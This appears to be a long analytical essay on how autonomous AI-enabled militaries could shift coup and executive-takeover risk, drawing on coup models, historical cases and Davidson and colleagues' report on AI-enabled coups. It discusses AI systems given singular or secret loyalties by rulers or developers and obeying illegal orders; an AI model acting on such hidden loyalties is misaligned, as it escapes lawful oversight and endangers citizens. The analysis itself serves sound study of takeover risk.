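Rulers can dismiss or bypass officers to change which humans control a force. Giving AI systems singular loyalty to the ruler changes how the machines respond to an unlawful order. A system built to put the law first would at least sometimes refuse, while a singularly loyal one would carry out the order, leaving the ruler with nobody to replace or go around.

Hill and Gerras (2024), who teach at the US Army War College, argue that totalitarian governments have a special reason to want weapons that make lethal decisions independently, because their own armies threaten them. Autonomous systems would make such a regime less dependent on soldiers who might challenge it and would increase central control over operations. Hill and Gerras expect shrinking workforces and fear of the United States to also push Russia and China toward these weapons.

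This is an argument from incentives, and Hill and Gerras do not cite a government that has bought weapons for this purpose. China gives it some support, since Xi has purged his generals and promoted AI at the same time. But a ruler who only thought his officers were incompetent would buy much the same decision tools, so the motive need not be fear of a coup.

Democracies could end up with such systems without anyone planning it. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) do not expect military AI to be loyal to leaders by default, and they think it will attract close scrutiny and strong pressure to make it follow the law. But they give several reasons why a flawed design might enter service anyway.

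Heads of state have an immediate interest in obedient AI systems, even if they don't plan to seize power, and they have the authority to demand them. A state that fears falling behind a rival will be tempted to deploy them before anyone has worked out the safeguards. War, a pandemic or political unrest would reduce scrutiny when orders are most likely to be improper.

Correct behaviour for an AI system is also hard to define. Laws, instructions, norms and ethics conflict, and in a constitutional crisis the authorities disagree about what is legal. The system may have too little information to judge, and the people running it could feed it false information about recent events. A system strict enough to prevent every coup might refuse too many lawful orders to be useful.

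Davidson and colleagues illustrate this with a scenario in which military officials buy robots to replace soldiers as tensions with a rival rise. The head of state insists that the robots should obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but give no clear guidance on which comes first. As a result, the robots sometimes obey his illegal orders. Everyone except perhaps the head of state could be acting in good faith.

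Such a flaw would be far harder to see than a purge. Newspapers can list dismissed generals, but whether the system puts the law or the president first might be set by one line in a classified specification. Davidson and colleagues also worry about secret loyalties, where someone at an AI developer, most likely a senior executive, makes the system serve that person while it appears to serve the state. This should worry rulers too, because a president who replaces disobedient generals with machines has to trust whoever trained them.

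Loyal machines could also remove the main drawback of coup-proofing, which is that a ruler who promotes loyal but mediocre generals risks losing the next war. Rulers with dangerous neighbours have had to take that risk seriously. A drone that obeys only the president can fly as well as any other. Lim's point about false reports would still apply to systems that depend on human reporting, and the ruler would still lack people willing to contradict him, but he would have to give up much less military capability to secure loyalty. How soon this could happen is uncertain. Davidson and colleagues are describing AI that surpasses the best human experts, together with robots that can fully replace soldiers, and no army has such robots yet.

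### Why a rival force can provoke a coup

Some rulers leave the army as it is and create another armed body to watch it, such as a presidential guard, a militarized police force or a militia. Scholars call this counterbalancing. The political scientist Erica De Bruin studied it in *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018), which combined new data on states' security forces over time with 16 case studies. Her later book draws on a dataset covering 100 countries, according to New Books Network's *Erica de De Bruin, "How to Prevent Coups D'État"*.

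De Bruin found that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance. The case studies suggest that this is mainly because counterbalancing gives some soldiers an incentive to fight back, rather than because plotters find it hard to coordinate several forces. However, rulers who counterbalance do not face fewer attempts, and creating a new force raises the odds of an attempt in the following year. De Bruin (2020), in *How to Prevent Coups d'État*, attributes this increase to the resentment the new force causes in the regular army.

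Ghana is an example of both effects. President Kwame Nkrumah built up a separate guard regiment, and army officers resented its privileges. They overthrew him in February 1966 while he was abroad. The guard fought for several hours at the presidential residence before surrendering.

To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose a president faces a 4% chance of a coup attempt each year and half of all attempts succeed. The yearly risk of overthrow is then 2%. A new guard halves the success rate to a quarter but doubles the chance of an attempt in its first year to 8%. The risk of overthrow that year is still 2%, and fighting in the capital is twice as likely. The president becomes safer only after the first year, when the chance of an attempt falls back to 4% and the risk of overthrow drops to 1%.

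An earlier paper by De Bruin found that counterbalancing often provokes the coups it is meant to prevent, according to Hamilton College. The Oslo peace research institute PRIO published a review of the book in which the reviewer said his own statistical work had also left him unimpressed by counterbalancing. He wanted De Bruin to test more measures of it, because the result for coup success might depend on the measure used. Rulers who already sense a plot are also more likely to create a new force, so some of the coup attempts that follow might have happened anyway.

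### Taking the codes away

Generals might react to losing their AI control points as they react to a new presidential guard. De Bruin's findings can only suggest this, because no ruler is known to have taken an autonomous force away from its officers. The grievance would be similar, since officers would lose status and influence and learn that the ruler did not trust them. They would also know that their position was about to get worse. A general whose codes expire next month has a reason to use them this month, and the danger is greatest if those codes can activate the force.

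When a ruler creates a new guard, the officers this offends still have the army's weapons. Officers who lose their control points lose weapons as well as status, so in a largely automated army they might resent the ruler but have no means to act. The riskiest period is therefore probably the middle of the transition, when generals can see the machines replacing them but still command enough soldiers for a coup. After that, a ruler with a loyal autonomous force would be safer than one with a guard, because the machines, unlike guards, would not need a reason to fight for the ruler.

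Rulers who act quickly also give officers less time to resist. A dismissed general loses his troops the same day, whereas a general who sees a rival guard forming has months to plan. Xi's purges have not led to any publicly known coup attempt, though China is secretive and this is only one case. Revoking officers' codes overnight would resemble a dismissal, while announcing that a new command will take over the codes in two years would give officers time to prepare. This is awkward for constitutional governments, because a lawful reform of who controls AI forces would normally be slow and public, and a ruler preparing an executive takeover would have good reason to avoid that route.

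## Whether control of AI forces makes a military takeover likelier

A ruler who leaves the codes for an AI-enabled force with senior officers avoids provoking them, but has to trust them not to use the codes in a coup. The risk depends partly on what a general stands to gain and lose, which McMahon and Slantchev model formally. It also depends on what the rest of the army would do, which their model leaves out.

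### When a coup pays

In the model, a ruler chooses a general and gives the general resources such as troops and weapons. The general then either stays loyal or attempts a coup. Afterwards, whoever is in charge has to fight a foreign enemy or a rebellion at home.

A general's chance of winning a fight depends on competence (θ), resources (m) and the opponent's resources (x):

p(m, x) = θm / (θm + x)

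A general of competence 1 whose resources equal the opponent's wins half the time. The formula applies both to fighting the threat, of size T, and to fighting the ruler's own defences (such as a presidential guard), of size d. McMahon and Slantchev set d at 1, but note that any other fixed value would leave their results unchanged.

Benefits run from 0, for someone dead or in prison, to 1, for a ruler. A loyal general enjoys a benefit b, but only if the army beats the threat, so loyalty is worth p(m, T) × b. A general who attempts a coup pays a cost c and has to beat both the ruler's defences and the threat to collect the full prize. That makes a coup worth p(m, d) × p(m, T) − c. A coup therefore pays when

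p(m, T) × [p(m, d) − b] > c

The table gives an example with invented numbers. In every row θ is 1, b is 0.4 and c is 0.1, so a coup is worthwhile when the figure in the fourth column is above 0.1.

| Situation | Chance of beating the threat | Chance of beating the ruler's defences | Gain from a coup, before its cost | Does a coup pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary army (m = 1, T = 1, d = 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 | No |
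| Control of AI forces weakens the ruler's defences (d = 0.25) | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 | Yes |
| The same, with a larger threat (T = 4) | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.08 | No |
| The same larger threat, but the general can also activate the AI forces (m = 4) | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.27 | Yes |

The generals in the first and second rows have the same number of troops. The only difference is that in the second row, the ruler's guard relies on machines that the general can ground. The power to block the use of such machines can therefore make a coup attractive to someone who already commands soldiers willing to act.

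In the third row, a larger threat restores loyalty, because a general who took power would probably lose it to the enemy. McMahon and Slantchev call this "circling the wagons". In the fourth row, the power to activate the machines can undo this effect. Machines that obey only the general help against the enemy as well as the ruler, so the enemy no longer deters a coup.

Automation could also lower the cost of a coup by reducing the number of people a plotter needs. If each person approached has a 5% chance of exposing the plot, a plot that needs 20 people stays secret about 36% of the time, and one that needs five about 77%. If the cost fell below 0.05, even the general in the first row would have reason to attempt a coup.

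Some AI-enabled forces would be more useful in a coup than others. McMahon and Slantchev assume in their model that resources are as useful in a coup as in a war, but they concede that submarines and fighter jets are probably exceptions. An admiral with a fleet of autonomous submarines poses little danger to the capital compared with an officer who commands armed ground robots and small drones that can patrol streets.

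### When the ruler misjudges the threat

In the model, no coup happens if the ruler knows how large the threat is, because the ruler keeps the general's resources low enough to make a coup unattractive. With the numbers in the second row, the ruler cuts those resources from 1 to about 0.54, which lowers the army's chance of beating the threat from 50% to 35%. Officers' control of AI forces would then weaken the country's military, but the ruler would stay in office.

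In the model, coups happen when the general knows more about the threat than the ruler does. Suppose the ruler believes the threat is 4 and leaves the general with full resources, expecting the loyalty shown in the third row. The general knows the threat is really 1, so he would gain from a coup. A cautious ruler could guard against this by cutting the general's resources to 0.54, but if the threat really were 4, the army's chance of beating it would fall from 20% to 12%. That is why McMahon and Slantchev blame coups more on the ruler's uncertainty than on the threats themselves.

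Armies tend to know more than rulers because assessing enemies is their job. AI could widen or narrow this gap. If intelligence software sends its findings only to military headquarters, the ruler depends on what officers pass on. If civilian officials can query the same data, their estimates should move closer to the army's, and the model implies that the danger shrinks.

Rulers of automated forces might also misjudge their own defences. McMahon and Slantchev assume both sides know how strong those defences are. But a president may believe the palace drones are under presidential control when a general can switch them off. Such a president would give the general too many resources, for the same reason that a president who overestimates the enemy would.

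The evidence for the model is mixed. McMahon and Slantchev cite two studies that found coups less likely during wars and international crises, when a threat is hard to dispute. By the same logic, coups should be most likely during a long peace, when people can disagree about dangers nobody has seen. This would apply to an army that automated for a war that never came.

Malian soldiers overthrew their president in March 2012, during a rebellion by Tuareg fighters. McMahon and Slantchev use the case to show that a threat persists after the government it threatened has fallen, but it also shows that a serious threat does not guarantee the army's loyalty. In the 2020s, officers took power in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger while their armies were fighting jihadist insurgents. Soldiers and rulers may have disagreed about how serious the insurgencies were, but McMahon and Slantchev acknowledge that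 disagreement is difficult to measure directly.

They also say that theirs is not a general model of coups, as it ignores how plotters organise and how they win over or neutralise units outside the plot. They mention that a very large and complicated army may be harder to organise against its ruler, which might explain why the Soviet, North Korean and Chinese armies stayed out of power. They expect such cases to be rare. Automation would weaken this protection, because an automated army could have the firepower of a huge one with far fewer people.

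### Armies that stand aside

Paine (2022) argues in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that armies can be disloyal to a dictator in two ways, by staging a coup or by failing to stop a popular uprising or rebellion. On this account, dictators fear competent armies more because they may not defend the regime than because they may stage a coup. Such armies often survive a change of regime intact, so their officers have little reason to save the ruler. A competent army stays loyal only against radical movements that threaten everyone at the top of the old regime, including its officers.

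This weakens the comforting result in the third row of the table. The general there does not attempt a coup, but fighting for the ruler is worth only 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.08. If rebels would let the general keep a position worth 0.2, the general does better by staying in barracks. (This calculation extends McMahon and Slantchev's model and is not taken from Paine.)

An officer who wants to stand aside needs only the power to block the use of force. In an ordinary army, a general who keeps one division in barracks leaves the ruler with the others, but a gatekeeper who can ground the whole autonomous force can leave the ruler with no troops to use. Citizens may welcome this if the ruler has ordered the force to fire on them, but an armed faction attacking an elected government would benefit just as much.

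Refusal can also turn into a takeover. In October 2025, soldiers of Madagascar's elite CAPSAT unit refused to act against mass protests led by young people. Within days the unit had ousted President Andry Rajoelina and installed one of its colonels, Michael Randrianirina, as leader. allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?* counts this among Africa's recent coups.

### Coups as a problem of coordination

Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) explains coups by what soldiers expect each other to do. As Tom Davidson summarised the argument in the AXRP interview, hardly anyone in an army wants to kill fellow soldiers, and everyone wants to end up on the winning side. So when a coup begins, each commander tries to work out what the others will do.

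Suppose ten brigade commanders will each back whichever side most of the others back. The army will stay with the president if all ten expect it to, even if they despise the president, and it will change sides if all ten come to believe it has done so, even if they would all have preferred the president. Both outcomes are stable, and a plotter has to move the army from the first to the second.

That is why plotters so often target broadcasters. A radio announcement that senior commanders support the coup is most useful when it is credible, so skilled plotters do not exaggerate. Seizing well-known buildings makes the claim more believable, as does every hour without public resistance. Plotters may also call the top officers together, announce that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and wait for someone to object. If nobody does, each officer leaves believing that the others support it.

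### Turkey in 2016 and Niger in 2026

Singh's book came out two years before a faction of the Turkish military tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, so the attempt is a fair test of its argument. On the evening of 15 July 2016, soldiers blocked the bridges over the Bosphorus in Istanbul and took the chief of the general staff hostage. Jets bombed the parliament in Ankara. The plotters seized the state broadcaster and made a newsreader announce that the military had taken power.

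The plotters failed to stop anyone from contradicting the announcement. Shortly after midnight Erdoğan appeared on a private news channel by video call and asked people to go out into the streets. The commander of the First Army, which covers Istanbul, said publicly that only a small group was behind the coup. Most units stayed out of it or opposed it, and by morning soldiers on the bridge were surrendering. The armed forces later put the number of participants at 8,651, about 1.5% of their personnel.

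This is what one would expect if Singh is right. The plotters had tanks and fighter jets, but commanders could see within hours that the army had not joined them. However, the plotters also started several hours early because the authorities had learned of the plan, and police and huge crowds resisted them. It is impossible to tell from one coup attempt how much each factor mattered.

In July 2023 General Abdourahamane Tiani, who led Niger's presidential guard, detained President Mohamed Bazoum. The army's leadership then declared its support for the coup, saying that it wanted to avoid a deadly clash between the forces. On 29 August 2026 Tiani's own government faced a mutiny. State media said that "hundreds of disaffected soldiers" had taken part, according to The National's *Niger crushes mutiny attempt at key airbase* (2026). *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed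 Coup* (Ehigiator, 2026) reports that state television went off air for just over an hour, and that the presidential guard, with Russian help, retook an air base in the capital. Hundreds of men were not enough to defeat the guard and its Russian allies, who were willing to fight, whereas in 2023 the rest of the army had little wish to fight the guard.

### Do machines have to be won over?

In Singh's account, commanders in a coup watch one another and guess who will win. An autonomous drone only checks for a valid key, so a general's radio broadcast has no effect on it. A general who held the only keys to the whole force would have no other units to win over, and so would not face the problem that defeated the Turkish plotters.

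No general is in that position. For many years an automated force will operate alongside human units, and its commander would still have to persuade those units not to intervene. Machines could make this easier, because a force that could reach the palace and the television stations within minutes would finish the coup before other commanders had called each other, and few people would have known about it beforehand.

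If several gatekeepers each control part of the autonomous force, plotters must still coordinate, but among fewer people. A small group can coordinate more easily, but each refusal matters more. If five generals control equal shares, one who refuses keeps a fifth of the machines out of the plot, whereas one reluctant battalion commander in Turkey would hardly have mattered.

The risk of a takeover also depends heavily on what AI systems do when two people claim to be in charge. Davidson suggested in the AXRP interview that loyalty from 10% of a country's AI systems could be enough for a coup if the other 90% were built to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. Inaction favours whoever moves first, even though it seems cautious. Having the systems defend the sitting government instead would protect it against generals, but it would also protect a president who had just closed parliament.

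Davidson also doubts that one person could easily control everything. An automated military would consist of hundreds of different AI systems running hundreds of kinds of equipment. Contractors and military security staff would review the designs. Davidson raised this as an obstacle to a takeover by an AI company, but a general who wanted to use the navy's drones as well as the army's would face it too.

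### How small a coup force can be

In their report on AI-enabled coups, Davidson and colleagues describe routes to a coup with autonomous weapons besides singular and secret loyalties. An attacker could hack the machines, or a senior officer could abuse procurement procedures to build what amounts to a personal guard.

They argue that even a partly automated army could be dangerous, since small forces have carried out coups before. Their examples, from De Bruin's book, are the 150 soldiers who overthrew President Léon M'Ba of Gabon, the 60 who deposed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and the ten who carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Other forces did not intervene because they feared bloodshed, learned what was happening too late, or thought the plotters had wide support.

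The examples show that a coup can begin with very few people, but they are weaker evidence about how often such coups work, because nobody has counted the tiny plots that failed. All three countries were also small, poor and newly independent or politically unstable. In Gabon, French troops flew in and restored M'Ba within days of the February 1964 coup. The political scientists Powell and Thyne, who maintain a widely used list of coups, count a coup as successful only if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, so by their rule this one failed.

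The contrast between ten soldiers in Ghana and 8,651 in Turkey supports Singh's view that numbers matter less than what everyone else does. It also suggests that AI would make the most difference in keeping other forces inactive. A general may need only a small part of an autonomous force to take the palace. Stopping the other forces from responding is harder, and a gatekeeper who can ground their machines would have a better way of doing that than a radio announcement.

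A general who can only block the use of AI forces cannot hold a capital alone, because someone has to occupy the ministries, detain the president and face the crowd. Such a general is more dangerous as an accomplice, who could ground the government's drones while a colonel with 150 men advances on the palace.

Holding power takes longer than seizing it and involves more people. In the interview, Davidson described a military government in Ghana that eventually returned power to civilians because so much of society was dissatisfied with it and would not cooperate. Davidson thinks very capable AI could also replace some of the people whose cooperation a government needs to stay in power. AI would have to run much of an economy to do this, which is much harder than guarding a palace.

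### How often coups and takeovers happen

Around half the world's countries have had a military coup since the 1950s, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?*, which draws on Singh's data. Most established democracies have not had one. *The hunt for stable democracy* (Svolik, 2014) counts 90 breakdowns of democracy between 1789 and 2008. Military coups caused 55 of them and executive takeovers 27, and the rest happened during civil wars or popular uprisings.

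In the journal article *Which Democracies Will Last?*, Svolik estimates that a new democracy has a 1 in 33 chance of breaking down each year. After about two decades, the risk of a coup drops sharply and the yearly chance of breakdown falls to 1 in 200. Over 20 years, a democracy would have a 46% chance of breaking down at the higher rate and about a 10% chance at the lower one. Svolik used a statistical model to look for an age at which the danger falls and stays down, and found one for coups but not for executive takeovers.

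The balance has since shifted from coups towards executive takeovers. In *Polarization versus Democracy*, Svolik (2019) examined 197 cases between 1973 and 2018 in which the monitoring group Freedom House downgraded a country from Free or Partly Free. Executive takeovers accounted for 88, more than any other cause. Svolik calculates that they were only slightly more common than coups before the 1990s, but have made up four in five democratic breakdowns since the 2000s.

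Worldwide counts that include dictatorships look different. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies since 1945. *Incumbent takeovers* (Baturo and Tolstrup, 2023) collects 495 cases in which sitting leaders expanded their own power, in both democracies and autocracies. *Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith, 2024) counts only sudden and illegal power grabs by sitting leaders, such as Fujimori's in 1992. *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups* (Yekple and Mitkov, 2026) takes its figures for recent years in Africa from Powell and Thyne.

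| Dataset | What it counts | Period | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline Center | Successful coups, broadly defined | 1945 to early 2026 | 472 | 5.8 |
| Baturo and Tolstrup | Leaders expanding their own power | 1918–2019 | 495 | 4.9 |
| Goldsmith | Sudden, illegal power grabs by leaders | 1950–2022 | 147 | 2.0 |
| Yekple and Mitkov | Successful coups in Africa | 2020–2025 | 11 | 1.8 |

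The definitions differ too much to compare the rows closely, and averages over long periods hide the trend. Coups became rarer after the Cold War and then returned in Africa. DW's *How Africa can halt the 'new wave' of coups* (2025) reports two coups and one foiled coup there within eight weeks in late 2025. About half of all African coup attempts since 1950 succeeded, compared with roughly two thirds of those since 2020, although counts of the recent failures vary. allAfrica gives five, including the one in Benin in December 2025, while Index on Censorship lists five from 2021 to 2023 alone.

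Executive power has been growing in far more places. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) found that 44 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2025, compared with 12 in 2005. One is the United States, where the report describes a rapid concentration of power in the presidency but finds elections largely unaffected so far. This measure is much broader than executive takeover, since a country can become less free without its ruler escaping all legal limits. *Why Democracies Survive* (Brownlee and Miao) notes that Freedom House counted 116 electoral democracies at the start of the 2010s and 115 at the end, so many damaged democracies survived or others replaced them.

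On these figures, a president is a greater threat to an established democracy than its generals are. That may not stay true once machines replace soldiers. Davidson and colleagues attribute the rarity of coups in mature democracies to soldiers who are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. If they are right, automation would remove the people who provide this protection.

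### Generals and rulers as seizers of power

A general who wants to seize power breaks the law with the first move and has to win quickly, whereas a ruler can gain more power slowly, through steps that are often lawful. A ruler can also openly ask for machines that obey the commander-in-chief, while a general who asked for weapons that obeyed only the general would cause alarm.

Leaders who extended their power from within office also stayed in power much longer than those installed by coups, according to *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a study of leaders from 1945 to 2024. This may be partly because leaders who take power by force teach their own officers how to do the same, as Niger's junta found in 2026.

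Generals have some advantages over rulers in attempting a takeover. They work closer to the machines and are more likely to know which approvals can actually stop a weapon and which are formalities. A ruler who attempts a sudden takeover has usually needed the army's support, and Fujimori had enough of it while Yoon did not. A ruler will still need that support as long as officers hold the control points, but a general who can activate the force may not need support from anyone else.

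Davidson's estimates mostly concern rulers and companies. In 2025, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, but called the number "very made up" and wondered whether it should be higher, since either the government or an AI company might carry one out. Davidson did not mention generals in that estimate, although the written report lists military officials among the likely leaders of such a coup. Davidson thought the danger of an executive coup was greater in countries such as China and Russia, whose rulers already face few checks on their power.

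Officers' control of AI forces probably adds most to the risk of a coup in countries where the army has recently governed or where people dispute who the lawful ruler is. Soldiers there already see a coup as possible, and a general who could activate the machines would have fewer colleagues to convince. In a long-established democracy, the added risk is likely to be small while soldiers still do most of the military's work, and harder to judge after that.

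A coup attempt can also help a ruler who survives it. Brownlee and Miao write that Erdoğan used the failed coup of July 2016 to begin a sweeping crackdown on the opposition, universities and the press, and that within two years he had turned a largely ceremonial presidency into a powerful one. A president who survived a coup by generals with access to autonomous weapons would have a strong argument for taking the access codes away from every general.

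## How indispensable officers gain a veto over policy

A president who leaves the codes for an autonomous force with the generals has to keep them content. If ministers give way on whatever the army cares about most, the generals never need to threaten a coup, and to outsiders the government appears to be making its own decisions. Officers have reason to prefer this to ruling directly, because military governments tend to be short-lived, even compared with other dictatorships, while an army that stays out of office can keep its influence through many changes of government.

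### The price of loyalty

The coup model that McMahon and Slantchev built also shows what a general's loyalty costs. Turned round, their condition for a coup means that the general stays loyal as long as

b ≥ p(m, d) − c / p(m, T)

As before, b is the benefit a loyal general enjoys, p(m, d) is the chance of beating the ruler's defences, p(m, T) is the chance of beating the threat, and c is the cost of a coup. The right-hand side is the least the general must receive to stay loyal.

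In the earlier illustration, the general of an ordinary army had an even chance in both fights and a coup cost 0.1, so the price was 0.5 − 0.1/0.5, or 0.3. When control of AI forces weakened the ruler's defences, the general's chance of beating them rose to 0.8 and the price to 0.6. A general who receives 0.4 gets 0.1 more than the price in the first case and 0.2 less in the second. If automation also halved the cost of a coup, the price would rise to 0.7.

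A ruler could raise b with a bigger defence budget, immunity from prosecution, control over promotions or a say in policy. This extends the original model, in which b costs the ruler nothing. In that model, b reflects how well the existing order treats the general's ethnic, regional or social group, and the ruler can raise it only by choosing a general from a more privileged group. McMahon and Slantchev do allow that b could include salaries, health care and pensions paid for by the ruler. Including policy concessions goes further but is plausible, since a government short of money may find it easier to give up a peace initiative than to fund a pay rise.

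The formula gives the least a general will accept, but a ruler might concede far more. A general who can ground the whole autonomous force during a rebellion could demand nearly anything, because the ruler might lose everything without that force. The general needs only the power to block its use. Even after the ruler concedes, the general still has the codes and can make new demands the following year.

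### Rulers who need the army against crowds

The bargaining is easiest to see in dictatorships. In *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators*, an essay on the 2011 Arab uprisings, Svolik argued that police and security agencies handle everyday repression, but only the army has the people, equipment and training to stop tens of thousands of protesters. Soldiers can also use those resources against the ruler, so they can ask for more than the job requires. Svolik suggests that the businesses run by the Egyptian and Syrian armies may be a modern version of the cash gifts that Roman emperors gave their guards.

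Soldiers can demand more from a ruler who needs them more. Tunisia's presidents kept their army small, poorly equipped and out of politics, and accepted that it might not save them. When protests overwhelmed the police in January 2011, the army's chief of staff refused to help and President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali fled.

Cuba in the 1930s was close to the opposite extreme, which Svolik calls military tutelage. Its governments could not keep order without the army. In 1936 President Miguel Mariano Gómez criticised the military budget and vetoed a bill to expand the army's role in rural schools. The army chief, Fulgencio Batista, asked Congress to impeach Gómez, and Congress complied because it expected a coup if it refused. The next president cooperated with the army for the rest of the decade.

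When the threat from mass opposition is small, the ruler doesn't need the army, and when it is very large, the ruler concedes everything to the army in advance. Between these extremes, neither side can be sure how far the other will go. Soldiers threaten to intervene, governments defy them to see whether they mean it, and sometimes one side miscalculates. In *Contracting on Violence*, Svolik (2013) therefore predicts that military intervention is most likely when the threat is intermediate, and finds support for this in data covering many countries.

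A country with few coups may have either an obedient army or one that always gets its way. Counting coups can't distinguish the two, although it does show where armies have intervened. *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Origins of Military Dictatorships* (Svolik 2012) reports that soldiers helped to install or remove about two of every three Latin American leaders between 1946 and 2008, while most communist governments in Eastern Europe kept firm control of their armies.

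McMahon and Slantchev doubt that soldiers often misjudge whether a ruler has kept the bargain, because armies help write their own budgets and can easily see when the government cuts them. This objection is weaker for an automated force, because a ruler could secretly remove a general from the list of commanders whose orders the machines accept. Generals who know this is possible might suspect it even when it has not happened.

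Svolik's argument assumes a large, labour-intensive army, and an AI-enabled force might be neither. The effect on the ruler would depend on who receives the machines. If the interior ministry gets enough of them to control a crowd, the ruler can do without the army, which Ben Ali could not do. If the generals hold the codes, the ruler needs them as much as Cuba's presidents needed Batista. David Hume, whom Svolik quotes, wrote in 1741 that a sultan could drive his subjects like animals but had to lead his soldiers "like men, by their opinion". A ruler with an autonomous force would have to win over only a few gatekeepers.

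### Promises a new democracy cannot keep

Democracies have less need of soldiers to repress their own citizens. Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni (2010), in *A Theory of Military Dictatorships*, explain why this can make a coup more likely. In their model, a rich elite builds an army to prevent democracy. When repression fails, the new democracy inherits that army and cannot reform it immediately. Everyone knows that it will do so at the first opportunity, because its voters would rather spend the money on public services, and that soldiers would then become ordinary workers.

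A promise of generous pay in later years is therefore worthless, and the government has to compensate soldiers while it still needs their restraint. The wage that prevents a coup is

w ≥ [β / (1 − β)] × γ × (wM − aL)

In this formula, γ is the chance that a coup succeeds, wM is a soldier's yearly income under military rule, and aL is a worker's yearly income in a democracy, including the value of public services. The discount factor β measures how much people value next year's income compared with this year's.

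Suppose, using invented numbers, that β is 0.9, a worker gets 1 and a soldier under military rule gets 3. If a coup has a 15% chance of success, the government must pay each soldier 2.7. It can barely afford this, because the highest wage it could fund is 3, which is what a junta would pay from the same taxes. If the chance is 20%, the government must pay 3.6, which no tax rate can fund. Soldiers then attempt a coup, even though both they and the citizens would be better off if the government could commit to paying them later.

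In the model, having fewer soldiers can make a coup harder to prevent. Suppose automation cuts the army to a tenth of its size while the spoils of power and the odds of a coup stay the same. Each soldier's share under military rule rises from 3 to 30. At a 15% chance of success, the wage that prevents a coup is now about 39, more than the 30 the government could pay. The government can no longer buy off the army because a worker's income doesn't make up for losing the chance at a share ten times larger. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves point out that weaker armies may sometimes be harder to control.

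McMahon and Slantchev object that a government cannot disband an army overnight, and that while the army remains, the threat of a coup should give the government enough reason to keep paying. This is fair for an army with 200,000 soldiers in barracks, but a government can abolish access codes more easily than regiments. If it could revoke every general's access in one night, generals would have much less reason to trust its promises.

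A foreign enemy makes those promises more believable. Acemoglu and colleagues find that democracy is more likely to survive when the country needs its army for national defence, since voters then have their own reason to keep it strong. Automation could weaken this effect too, because a country with a dangerous neighbour would still need its drones but might not need the particular officers who control them.

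The historical support is suggestive at best. Acemoglu and colleagues point to Costa Rica, which disbanded its army in 1949 and became the most stable democracy in Latin America, while armies seized power in Guatemala and El Salvador. But farmland was also more equally distributed in Costa Rica, which in their model makes both large armies and coups less likely, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of disbanding the army.

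### Turkey, Myanmar and Pakistan

Few elected governments have faced an army that controls an autonomous force, but several have governed alongside an army they could not overrule.

| Country | Legal instrument | A decision the army blocked or shaped | What became of the veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | A National Security Council on which commanders held half the seats | A programme against political Islam in 1997, including school reform | Parliament made the council clearly advisory in 2001 and cut its powers further in 2003 |
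| Myanmar | A quarter of the seats in parliament, enough to stop major constitutional amendments | Attempts to reduce the army's powers in 2015 and 2020 | The army seized power in 2021 and kept the constitution that gives it the seats |
| Pakistan | Mostly informal until 2025; now constitutional powers over the top command and nuclear forces | A 2008 plan to put the main intelligence agency under the interior ministry | It has lasted, and parliament has written more of it into law |

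Turkey's 1982 constitution, which the military drafted after a coup, put five commanders and five civilians on the National Security Council. The cabinet had to give "priority consideration" to the council's decisions, though in theory it could reject them. On 28 February 1997 the commanders presented Prime Minister Necmettin Erbakan, who led an Islamist party, with a list of measures against religious influence in public life. One was eight years of compulsory schooling, which would close the religious middle schools. Tanks had driven through a district near Ankara earlier that month. Erbakan signed, tried to delay, and resigned in June. The next government passed the school law in August.

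The council lost its power even though the army kept its weapons. Turkey wanted to join the European Union, which asked for civilian control of the military. Parliament gave civilians a majority on the council, and in 2003 it let them serve as secretary general, a post previously reserved for senior officers. The general staff tried again to intervene in April 2007, with an online statement aimed at the ruling party's candidate for president, Abdullah Gül. The government called an early election and won it, and Gül took office. In the model's terms, officers now risked more by attempting a coup, so the government had to concede less to keep them loyal. Some danger remained, as the failed coup of 2016 showed.

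Myanmar's army had a stronger written veto, but it covered fewer decisions. Proposals to weaken it won majorities in parliament in 2015 and 2020 but fell short of the three quarters required. The commander-in-chief also chose the ministers of defence, home affairs and border affairs. But officers could not stop ordinary laws. The constitution barred Aung San Suu Kyi, the leader of the largest party, from the presidency. So in 2016 her party used its majority to create a new post for her, state counsellor, over the officers' objections.

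The army seized power in February 2021, alleging electoral fraud after that party won a second landslide. The army's privileges were safe, so its motive for taking such a risk is not obvious. One possible reason is that the commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, was months from compulsory retirement. The constitution protected the army as an institution, but that protection does little for a general about to lose his post. Concessions that keep the officer corps loyal may not satisfy the commander who can order a coup.

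Pakistan's army had great influence for decades without such a guarantee. In 1998 its chief, General Jehangir Karamat, proposed a National Security Council with a permanent role for the army. Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif, who had just won a landslide, forced him to resign. A year later, when Sharif was less popular, he tried to dismiss Karamat's successor, Pervez Musharraf, and the army overthrew him. Svolik uses the two confrontations to show that elected governments may take more risks with their armies than dictators do because they hope public support will protect them. In July 2008 another elected government announced that the interior ministry would control Inter-Services Intelligence, the country's most powerful spy agency, but backed down within a day.

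Parliament has since given the army chief powers that earlier chiefs lacked. The *Constitution (Twenty-seventh Amendment) Act, 2025* (The Gazette of Pakistan, 2025) makes the army chief also Chief of the Defence Forces. The prime minister appoints the commander of a new National Strategic Command, but must choose an army officer on the army chief's recommendation. Under the *Pakistan Army (Amendment) Act, 2025* (National Assembly of Pakistan, 2025), no court may question that appointment, and the army chief's term restarts from the announcement of the post of Chief of the Defence Forces.

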